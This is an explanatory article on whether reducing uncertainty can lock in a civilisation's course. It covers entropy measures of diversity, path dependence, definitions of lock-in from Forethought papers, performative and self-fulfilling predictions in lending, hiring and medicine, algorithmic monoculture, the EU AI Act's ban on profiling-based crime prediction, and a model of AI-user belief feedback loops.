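# Whether reducing uncertainty can lock in a civilisation's course and remove its capacity for correction

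## What uncertainty, lock-in and correction mean

Societies work hard to reduce uncertainty about the future. Weather services forecast storms, statistical offices count populations, banks score borrowers, police forces keep records, and governments and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for all of these tasks. Much of this work is meant to help people avoid or correct mistakes. Some writers on technology and the long-term future fear that a civilisation that removes enough uncertainty will lock itself into one course and lose the means of noticing that the course is wrong. Others argue that correction depends on information, or that no society could become that predictable.

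Part of this disagreement is about what the terms mean. "Uncertainty" covers at least three things, "lock-in" has competing definitions, and "error correction" can mean either keeping something as it was or improving it.

### Three things people mean by uncertainty

*Outcome uncertainty* is how unsure an informed observer is about where a society will end up. *Diversity of belief* is how widely opinions, methods or values vary within the society. *Predictability of people* is how well decision-makers such as governments or employers can foresee what individuals will do. "Reduced uncertainty" may mean that outcome uncertainty or diversity of belief has fallen, or that people have become easier to predict. Any of these can happen without the others.

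Diversity has a standard measure, the entropy that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced for the study of communication. If $p_i$ is the share of people who hold view $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a quarter of the population holds each of four views. Each view contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the total is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which view a randomly chosen person holds. If the shares shift to 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the large group contributes about 0.04 and each small one about 0.07, for a total of about 0.24 bits. There are still four views, but someone who always guesses the majority view will be right 97 per cent of the time.

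Bits are hard to picture, so researchers often convert them into an "effective number" of equally common views by raising 2 to the power $H$. The even split gives 4 and the lopsided one about 1.2. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, apply this measure to large language models, the AI systems that generate text. They break the models' answers into separate claims, group claims that mean the same thing, and calculate the effective number of claims.

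The same formula measures outcome uncertainty if $p_i$ stands for the probability of a future instead of a share of people, which may be one reason people confuse diversity with outcome uncertainty. If four religions divide a country evenly, and each passes on its faith to children so reliably that an observer expects the same division in five hundred years, the country's religious diversity is 2 bits but its religious outcome uncertainty is close to zero. A country where 97 per cent of people follow one elderly prophet with no successor has little religious diversity, but its religious future could easily be very uncertain.

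Economists have tried to measure uncertainty by how much forecasters disagree. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) used a survey that asked the same forecasters for both single best guesses about inflation and output and probabilities across a range of outcomes. The spread of the best guesses tended to understate the uncertainty in the probabilities. Forecasters who all predict 3 per cent inflation may each think that 1 or 5 per cent is quite possible.

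Predicting what people will do is different from predicting what will happen to their society. A government with everyone's phone records might know who will attend tomorrow's protest but have no idea whether a drought will bring the government down next year. Its citizens may also be easy to predict while disagreeing about everything, as a committed socialist and a committed libertarian are.

All three kinds of reduced uncertainty can rest on knowledge or on false certainty, meaning confidence greater than the evidence supports. Doctors may agree on a treatment because good trials favoured it, or because they all learned from one mistaken textbook, and the entropy of their opinions is the same either way. A police force may believe it can tell which prisoners will reoffend even though its risk scores are barely better than chance. Planners may be sure of a country's future because they understand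 it, or because nobody dares to bring them bad news. Measuring how much people agree, or how confident they are, therefore doesn't show whether they have learned anything.

### Lock-in and path dependence

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) traces the concept to the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. He notes that it has since been applied to almost any process in which someone can find increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next more attractive. An article of the same name on the economic history site EH.Net explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use that gauge. An early lead for one gauge, won more or less by accident, can therefore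 grow.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that when people choose between technologies of this kind, the result may be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally. Knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win. Market shares become hard to shift afterwards, which Arthur calls "lock-in". The process is also "non-ergodic", which means roughly that the effects of early accidents do not average out over time.

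Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman carry the word over to whole civilisations in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a long paper on what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, would make possible. In their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
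- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

Uncertainty here means that of an imaginary "hyper-informed observer" who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so would a moment after which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely ever to leave that range.

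This defines lock-in in terms of outcome uncertainty, as a large and lasting fall in the entropy $H$ over long-run futures. The claim that reduced uncertainty causes lock-in is therefore trivial if "uncertainty" means outcome uncertainty. It has content only if it is about diversity of belief or the predictability of people. The claim is then that fewer long-run futures stay open when a society's members come to think alike, or when its rulers can foresee what those members will do.

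It also matters whose uncertainty falls. The imaginary observer already knows far more than anyone inside the society. A country that takes a census or builds a better climate model becomes less ignorant, but its possible futures narrow only if people then act on what they have learned in ways that rule some out.

Economic models give some reason to take the substantive claim seriously. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, noted that the tendency to lock-in can get worse when people form rational expectations about which technology others will choose later. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, reran Arthur's model with more uncertainty on the consumers' side and found that this could suppress lock-in, so that rival technologies tended to stay in competition. Both results concern simple models of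 buyers choosing products. They show that predictability among individuals can help to close off outcomes, but they do not show that it does so for a civilisation.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead defines lock-in as a state in which some set of ideas or values is dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Because this definition includes the loss of diversity, anyone who adopts it can no longer treat whether uniform belief leads to lock-in as an open question. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls key aspects of a civilisation's future locked in when they are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it depends on who is able to change what, which is hard to determine for, say, an AI system designed to dislike certain changes.

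William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) raises a further objection to defining lock-in by the inability to change course. Such a definition excludes rulers who control society indefinitely and could change its course at any time but won't, although they are among the cases that worry people most. MacAskill prefers the definition by Finnveden and colleagues, but points out that it has no sharp boundary, since nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". He treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence. On this view, a society that has locked in some feature can keep changing. If one country came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, and its rise could still have narrowed what the far future would look like.

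From here on, *lock-in* means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes for some feature of society remain likely than before.

### What correction requires

Capacity for correction is a society's ability to detect a mistake, find an alternative and switch to it. Suppose, for example, that a regulator licenses a painkiller that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The manufacturer had tested it on 3,000 people, so there was about a three-in-four chance that none of them would develop liver failure.

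First, the mistake has to produce an error signal, an observation that would be different if the belief or policy were wrong. The trial gave hardly any signal, because it would probably have shown no harm whether or not the drug was safe. Once a million people have taken the painkiller, about a hundred will have suffered liver failure from it, which is enough to provide a signal.

Correction also requires someone to notice the error. The hundred patients are spread across many hospitals, liver failure has other causes, and most of the doctors see only one puzzling case. Connecting the cases with the drug takes a system that pools their reports, or one persistent pharmacist. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a theoretical paper on differences in how people model the world, argues that nobody can determine in advance who will detect which error first, and that the first to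 see it may be in the minority. It concludes that a society facing unpredictable change should preserve a variety of error-detectors, much as a variety of species helps an ecosystem survive a disturbance. If that is right, a fall in diversity of belief weakens detection even when the majority is correct about most things.

Next, an alternative has to exist. Patients can take another painkiller or go without. If the drug were the only treatment for a fatal disease, doctors might rightly go on prescribing it even if they knew exactly how much harm it does. Finally, someone must have the power to switch. A regulator has this power if it can withdraw the licence over the manufacturer's objections, while a doctor who discovers the harm can switch only his or her own patients.

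Correction fails if any one of these four conditions is missing, so reducing uncertainty can either help correction or prevent it. The pooled reports are a form of record-keeping, and without them the deaths would look like bad luck. But a government that can predict what its critics will do may also be able to stop them before they have the power to change anything.

Lock-in is different from losing the capacity for correction, though people often confuse the two. A society with no working means of correction might still have an open future because accidents keep changing its course, while one that has settled on a course might keep every means of leaving it. Finnveden and his co-authors concede in their Forethought paper that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make someone's current best guess permanent from a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind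 but, after long reflection, is unlikely to do so. Only the rash decision looks like a disaster, and the two cases differ in whether the society can still correct itself.

### Restoring, revising and the cost of turning back

Engineers use "error correction" for methods that keep a stored message intact. In the simplest one, a computer keeps three copies of every digit, and if one copy changes by accident, the computer uses the value the other two share. It compares the copies only with each other and doesn't check whether the message is true, so it will also preserve any false sentence in the original.

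Correction can *restore* an existing standard or *revise* it. Fixing a misprint in an official drug leaflet restores the intended text, but if a doctor finds that the official dose is too high, someone has to revise the dose. A regulator also revises when it compares its earlier decision to allow a painkiller with what happened to patients and withdraws the drug. Arguments that AGI could hold an institution to its founding goals for a very long time rely mainly on restoring, which does not improve the goals themselves.

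Restoring can also protect people's ability to revise. An accurate vote count, for example, keeps an election faithful to what voters marked on their ballots, which lets them use it to change their government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that building one might take some of the same procedures that would lock in more specific values, and that its builders would have to leave out whatever prevented progress. A mistake in the list of endorsed sources would be hard to fix, because the institution would protect that list from change too.

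Lock-in that is hard to reverse also differs from lock-in that is strictly irreversible, and much of the social-science literature is about the first kind. Arthur describes economies settling on a technology that is "not easy to change" with ordinary taxes or subsidies. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, writes that political courses of action can become "almost impossible to reverse". *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (2009) derives conditions under which a market escapes from a technology it had settled on. Historical examples of lock-in that is hard to reverse are therefore weak evidence that a civilisation could lock itself in for good.

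*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a collapse that reduces civilisation's capacities for generations or even centuries, with recovery still possible, from one in which people survive but permanently lose the conditions for rebuilding. Two disasters that do similar damage at the start could lead to very different futures, depending on whether knowledge and the ability to coordinate survive. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why the survivors would never manage to reorganise, and listing the initial damage does not explain that.

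### The views and the questions that divide them

Writers who fear that reducing uncertainty will lock in a civilisation's course describe three ways this could happen. Predictions could shut out alternatives that are rated low, a common source that everyone trusts could entrench false beliefs, and surveillance combined with exact copying could make institutions permanent. Two opposing views are that better information makes errors easier to correct and that societies stay too unpredictable for anyone to lock them in. The five views disagree about whether less randomness keeps a society in a bad state for longer, whether AI is narrowing what people think and study, whether anyone can still correct rulers who watch everyone, and how valuable it is to keep options open.

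## The view that predictions shut out the alternatives they rate low

When a bank turns down an applicant because it expects her to default, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. The philosopher Carissa Véliz uses cases like this to support a general warning in *Prophecy* (April 2026), her book on forecasting from ancient oracles to AI. The University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* lists among the book's main claims that predictions about humans tend to fulfil themselves and that a free and robust society needs better preparation instead of more prediction.

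In an essay for *The Economist*, *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (2026), Véliz argues that predictions about people are closer to commands than to descriptions, because whoever believes them acts on them. Roman authorities sometimes banned prophecies of the emperor's death because they tended to lead to his murder. A lender who predicts that someone will struggle financially refuses them credit, which makes the struggle more likely. Her central point is that "self-fulfilling prophecies act like perfect crimes because they don't produce error signals". If an AI system rates someone unemployable and most companies use similar systems, that person will not get a job, and no data will show whether they would have been a great employee.

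Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard business scholar, described a related loss in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that technology companies turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell them to businesses that profit from knowing what people will do. The surest way to make such a prediction come true is to steer the behaviour, often without people noticing. Zuboff asserts a "right to the future tense" against this, meaning the right to imagine a future, promise it to others and bring it about by one's own will. One of her examples is a car that a lender can disable remotely when the driver misses a payment. The lender no longer has to trust the driver's promise, and the driver loses the chance to explain or renegotiate.

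Zuboff's complaint would apply even if every prediction were correct. Véliz's point about error signals is more relevant to the capacity for correction because it concerns whether a society can find its mistakes.

### What the employer never sees

Suppose an employer's model gives an applicant a 20 per cent chance of doing well in a job, and the employer hires only people whose predicted chance is above 50 per cent. The employer can check the model against the people it hired, who may well have done fine, but it never finds out how the rejected applicant would have performed, so the prediction about that applicant remains untested.

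Now suppose that she spends the next year out of work because other employers turned her down too. The gap on her CV lowers her next score, and her skills may get rusty. This time the prediction has changed the outcome, and a forecast that she would struggle to find work is self-fulfilling. Véliz's essay conflates this problem with the problem of missing outcomes. Both hide mistakes, but hiring a few low scorers as an experiment would solve only the problem of missing outcomes. It would not show how much harm the low scores had already done.

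Missing outcomes alone can lead a model badly astray. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can easily be restated in terms of lending. Nine in ten applicants are type A, the rest are type B, and all would repay. The lender uses a crude model that can only express how strongly to prefer B to A. If the lender could see outcomes for all applicants, retraining would set that preference to zero and everyone would get a loan. But if the model starts with even a slight preference for B, the lender accepts only Bs. They all repay, and retraining on their records pushes the preference as high as it can go. The lender ends up refusing nine-tenths of its good customers, even though every loan it makes is repaid. A less crude model could rate the two types separately, but it would still have no data about the As.

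Predictions can also create misleading data. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, imagine police captains who get daily computer forecasts of crime hotspots. Unknown to everyone, a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots, where they record more crime, and after a month the forecasts look right. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard work, rotating officers through the hotspots without patrolling them more heavily. She notices that recorded crime doesn't match the forecasts and starts looking for the fault. King and Mertens allow that the first captain might see weak evidence of a fault, since extra patrols don't always find crime, but the first captain has much less reason to suspect one.

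### Stable models and good models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this kind of feedback into mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model's prediction misses on a case $Z$. Perdomo and his co-authors let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that result from using it:

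$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the smallest loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Engineers who retrain a stable model on fresh data get the same model back. The model may still not be optimal, because retraining compares it with the alternatives only on data that the current model generated, and another model would have generated different data.

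A bank might forecast a single number, the share $\theta$ of its customers who will default, and charge more interest the higher the forecast. At the lowest rate, 10 per cent default. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises interest enough to push another 0.5 per cent of customers into default, so the actual share is $0.10 + 0.5\theta$. The bank starts with a forecast of 10 per cent and sees 15 per cent default. It retrains, forecasts 15 and sees 17.5, then forecasts 17.5 and sees 18.75. The forecasts approach 20 per cent, where the forecast equals the share of customers who default.

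An auditor would find nothing wrong with the forecast of 20 per cent. Yet if the bank had forecast zero and charged everyone the lowest rate, only half as many customers would have defaulted. Forecasting zero would also have given a better score on the model's own measure, average squared error. This error is $0.10 + 0.3\theta$, where $\theta$ is the forecast, so it is 0.16 for the stable forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of zero. The bank may not mind the additional defaults if the extra interest covers its losses, but the customers who default because of the higher rate have a reason to object.

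Perdomo and his co-authors also worked out when repeated retraining settles down. It converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The bank example uses squared error, which makes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal, so the condition is that one extra point in the forecast produces less than one extra point of defaults. It produces half a point, so the bank's distance from 20 per cent halves each time. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

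This theorem partly undercuts the view that predictions lock things in. When people react weakly enough to a model, retraining ends at the same place wherever it started, so early accidents don't matter in the long run. Path dependence requires a stronger reaction. Suppose the bank has only two interest rates and charges the higher one whenever its forecast exceeds 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of customers default at the lower rate and 30 per cent at the higher rate, forecasts of 10 and 30 per cent are both stable and accurate. A bank that begins with a mistaken forecast of 25 per cent will move to 30 and stay there.

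Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data shift little and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general stable models can be far from optimal, and develops ways to reduce performative risk directly. But performative risk measures the decision-maker's prediction loss, so even an optimal model may not be good for the people it concerns. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. A record of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence that acting on them was wise.

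### A medical model that does harm and stays accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to use less of it. The hospital decides to keep it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they tend to die sooner. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would benefit no longer get it, and patients who gain little still do.

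An example with invented numbers shows how the new policy affects the model's accuracy. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 per cent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 per cent survive with it and 20 per cent without. The two groups' survival rates are therefore 60 and 40 per cent when everyone is treated, and 60 and 20 per cent under the new policy. Medical researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The new policy raises the AUC from 0.60 to about 0.71 but lowers overall survival from 50 to 40 per cent. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

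Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under simple conditions. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one now treats only those whose predicted outcome exceeds a threshold. If treatment helps every group and the hospital gives it to patients with a good prognosis, the AUC never falls after deployment. It can rise even when the hospital used to treat everyone and the new policy therefore denies some patients a helpful treatment, just as it can when the hospital used to treat no one and some patients benefit. In simulations with milder assumptions about the treatment than the radiotherapy example requires, the researchers still found harmful models whose AUC had risen.

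Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, many of the predicted heart attacks will not happen. The model's AUC then falls, and an administrator might scrap a model that was helping doctors save lives.

Checking the model's calibration does reveal that something has changed. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. In the invented example only 20 per cent do after the new policy, so the model is no longer calibrated. The paper proves that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only where treatment has no effect. Loss of calibration is therefore an error signal, although it doesn't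 show whether the change was for better or worse. If the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new version will predict 20 per cent survival for fast tumours. That prediction is correct as long as nobody treats them, so the error signal disappears while the policy continues to harm patients.

These proofs show that harmful models can pass common tests, but not how many do. The authors used no patient data, and they leave continuous features and more varied treatment policies to later work. Still, they note that drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance, the measure that can hide the harm.

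### When many employers use one model

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another. If five employers judge her independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of rejecting her, all five will do so about 3 per cent of the time. If they share one model and one cut-off, all five will reject her 50 per cent of the time. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that, in some scenarios, every firm gains by adopting an algorithm slightly more accurate than its own judgement, but the firms end up with worse employees overall because they all make the same mistakes.

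*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study of actual hiring. It uses about 4 million applications from pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommends them or doesn't, and employers typically reject those it doesn't recommend. The company stores the game results and reuses them for any application within 330 days, so one bad session can hurt someone's applications to several employers, even when the models differ.

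Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, ten independent decisions would all be rejections in about one case in 6,000, though people who apply often may choose stricter positions than average. Bommasani and colleagues used the rejection rates for the positions in question and still found more blanket rejection than chance would produce. By contrast, when they re-examined an experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, they found blanket rejection about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted callbacks instead of test results, so the comparison is only suggestive.

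In the same study, the shut-out was far from total. The researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Most people in the data applied only once. The study also doesn't show whether the people the models rejected would have done the jobs well, which is the information Véliz says is missing.

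Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share a model. When the first firm hires its favourite, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. A shared model may change who is left out, but so would separate models, and a single ranking is easier to inspect for discrimination. A shared model could also combine all the information that separate firms would have used. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, a shared model that averaged the firms' separate estimates chose better people than the firms did on their own, but firms that each made their own estimate did better than firms that shared a single estimate.

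This reply works well against the claim that monoculture creates more losers, but less well against the claim that it hides mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan think that a failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her profile, and it will then collect no evidence that they were wrong. Separate systems might at least pass over different people. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single system could also explore, by giving a bonus to candidates it has little data on, but they doubt that users would accept this, since someone buying a car doesn't want one that is probably worse just so that later customers can learn from it.

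Hiring decisions shut out people, but a civilisation's course would be locked in only if policies, technologies or lines of research were shut out in the same way. That would require most of those who choose between them to rely on similar forecasts, and nobody to try the options rated low. The evidence from pymetrics shows that a shared supplier can link the decisions of many firms, but it doesn't show that a whole society has lost its alternatives in this way.

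### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction can prevent the outcome it foretells. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the Biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. Its people repented, and the city survived. Traffic forecasts can work the same way, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes. Drivers who expect a jam on the main road take another route, and the jam doesn't form.

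A self-defeating prediction produces an error signal, often an obvious one. King and Mertens also describe a police captain who sends officers away from predicted hotspots to spare them stress. Hardly anyone is there to record crime, so the forecasts fail and she has reason to ask why. Repeated retraining may not fix the problem. In one of the counterexamples by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so a model retrained on the latest result swings between 1 and 0 for ever and is obviously wrong each time.

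Véliz's claim that predictions about people tend to fulfil themselves is too broad to show where errors will go unnoticed, because whether a prediction fulfils itself depends on how people respond to it. A forecast of hardship leads to more hardship if people respond by withholding credit, and to less if they respond by offering help. The danger arises when decision-makers give up on whoever or whatever the forecast rates low.

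### Random exceptions and trials

A fairly direct remedy for missing outcomes is to accept some people the model would reject and see how they do. Suppose a model gives each applicant in a rejected group a 20 per cent chance of doing well, and the employer hires 50 of them at random. If 20 of the 50 do well, the employer has good reason to doubt the model's estimate, because a result at least that good would occur only about once in a thousand times if the model were right. In the lending example by Valdrighi and colleagues, a handful of random loans to type A would reveal the mistake at once.

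The philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, also favours having firms randomise, but for reasons of fairness. Hedden and Raghavan report her argument that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably object if an alternative would spread the chances more evenly with little sacrifice. Randomising would also supply the missing data.

Accepting people at random can do harm. Some of the 50 new employees will do badly, and a court that released prisoners at random to test a risk score would risk other people's safety. A single firm also bears the losses from its experiment, while its competitors may benefit from what it learns. Valdrighi and colleagues offer a method for lenders that needs no random acceptances. The lender sets upper and lower limits on how likely each rejected person was to repay, and trains the model against the worst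 case within those limits. They prove that each round of retraining stays within a bounded distance of what full information would give. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every repayment known. The guarantee is weak if the lender knows little about the people it rejects, because the limits are then wide.

Hiring or lending at random doesn't show whether predictions are changing outcomes. Testing that requires comparing cases in which people use the prediction with cases in which they don't. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some doctors, chosen at random, get access to the model. If the patients of doctors with access die sooner, the model is doing harm, however accurate it looks. King and Mertens also argue for control groups, but warn that people often need to act on predictions before a proper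 experiment is feasible.

These remedies weaken the argument that prediction must remove the means of correction, because they restore an error signal without giving up prediction. But someone has to choose to adopt them, and an organisation whose records already look excellent has little incentive to.

### The European ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. This contradicts Véliz's claim in *The Economist* that there are no rules for prediction.

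The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act's recitals also exclude from the ban tools that use suspicious transactions to look for financial fraud by companies, and tools that help customs officers predict where drugs are likely to be. Because the ban concerns predictions about individuals, it generally doesn't cover forecasts about places. A police force can still send extra patrols to hotspots predicted by a computer, as the first of King and Mertens's captains did.

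The Act permits AI systems for hiring and credit scoring but classes them as high-risk. Their developers will have to meet extra duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027. If a system keeps learning after its release, for example, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape its future inputs. The Act does not require employers or banks to accept anyone at random or to run a trial.

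## The view that a trusted common source can entrench false beliefs

A gardener convinced that coffee grounds kill slugs tells an AI chatbot so. The company that makes the chatbot trains its next version on conversations like hers. When she asks about slugs a year later, the chatbot recommends coffee grounds. She takes this as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own, and she sounds surer in her next conversation.

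In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop can leave a whole population certain of something false. The people in their model never stop collecting good evidence, but it affects them less and less because they keep counting the old evidence again. Véliz, by contrast, worries about evidence that nobody collects, such as how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

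### How the loop works

Everyone in the model estimates the same unknown number $\mu$. In each round, each person takes a measurement with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ rounds, a person's private estimate $\hat\mu$ is the average of their own measurements. Its precision (one divided by its variance) is $p_t = t/\sigma^2$, so people rightly become surer of their private estimates as they take more measurements.

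Each person also has a combined belief, which adds what he or she hears from others. Its precision is $q$ and its best guess is $\hat\nu$. Others can see only this combined belief. Person $i$ updates it as follows:

$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}$$

$$\hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}$$

The number $w_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ trusts $j$. At 1, $i$ accepts $j$'s stated precision in full, and at 0.1, $i$ treats $j$'s belief as a tenth as precise as $j$ claims. Adding precisions is correct when the sources are independent, as with two thermometers in the same room. Here they aren't, because $j$'s belief already contains some of what $i$ told $j$ earlier.

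The most important case has one AI and $N-1$ users who never talk to each other. The AI trusts each user to degree $\lambda_1$, which represents how strongly its developers train it on users' beliefs, and each user trusts the AI to degree $\lambda_2$. If every user's belief has precision $q$, the AI accepts $\lambda_1 q$ from each user, or $(N-1)\lambda_1 q$ in total. Each user then accepts a fraction $\lambda_2$ of that total. One trip from the users to the AI and back therefore multiplies the original precision by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The feedback fades if this factor is less than 1, but if it is more than 1, the feedback grows stronger with each trip and false beliefs persist.

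Qiu and colleagues derive the threshold from a table of who trusts whom, with the AI in the first row and column. With three users it looks like this, and each further user adds a row and a column of the same kind:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each round applies this matrix to the precisions of the round before. In the long run the growth depends on the matrix's spectral radius $\rho$, the size of its largest eigenvalue. To find it, give the AI the value $x$ and every user the value $y$, and look for a factor $\eta$ by which the matrix simply scales both. The first row requires $\eta x = (N-1)\lambda_1 y$, and the others require $\eta y = \lambda_2 x$. Multiplying the two equations gives $\eta^2 = (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so

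$$\rho(W) = \sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}$$

The square root appears because a full trip takes two rounds. With 100 users and one AI, trust just above 0.1 in each direction crosses the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. People can therefore discount what the AI tells them by almost nine-tenths and still end up in the loop.

### Why early errors outweigh later evidence

Writing out the update rule over many rounds gives

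$$q_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} W^k\,p_{t-k}$$

What people knew $k$ rounds ago has been multiplied by the matrix $k$ times, so above the threshold it has grown by a factor of about $\rho^k$. A new measurement has not yet been multiplied, and by the time it has, the older ones have grown further. In the end, the measurements from the $n$th round have a weight roughly proportional to $\rho^{-n}$.

Suppose 100 users and their AI trust each other to degree 0.11, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1.1. The first ten rounds of measurements account for about 61 per cent of everyone's final belief. Everything after the fiftieth round accounts for less than 1 per cent, even if people keep measuring for a million rounds. Meanwhile, their confidence grows by about 10 per cent a round without limit.

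The theorem as printed is wrong that above the threshold the private estimate $\hat\mu$ has no chance of settling on the truth, because $\hat\mu$ is the average of a person's own measurements and approaches the truth whatever anyone trusts. The proof in the appendix defines the error with the combined belief $\hat\nu$, so the theorem must be about $\hat\nu$. The appendix also makes the weight of later rounds shrink faster than the update rule implies, but the conclusion still holds.

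The theorem also shows only that people will never be exactly right, not how wrong they will be. In the example with 100 users, if only the users take measurements, the final belief is about as accurate as a plain average of everyone's measurements over 21 rounds. Its typical error is about 2 per cent of the error in a single measurement. The users are far too confident in an estimate that is very nearly correct.

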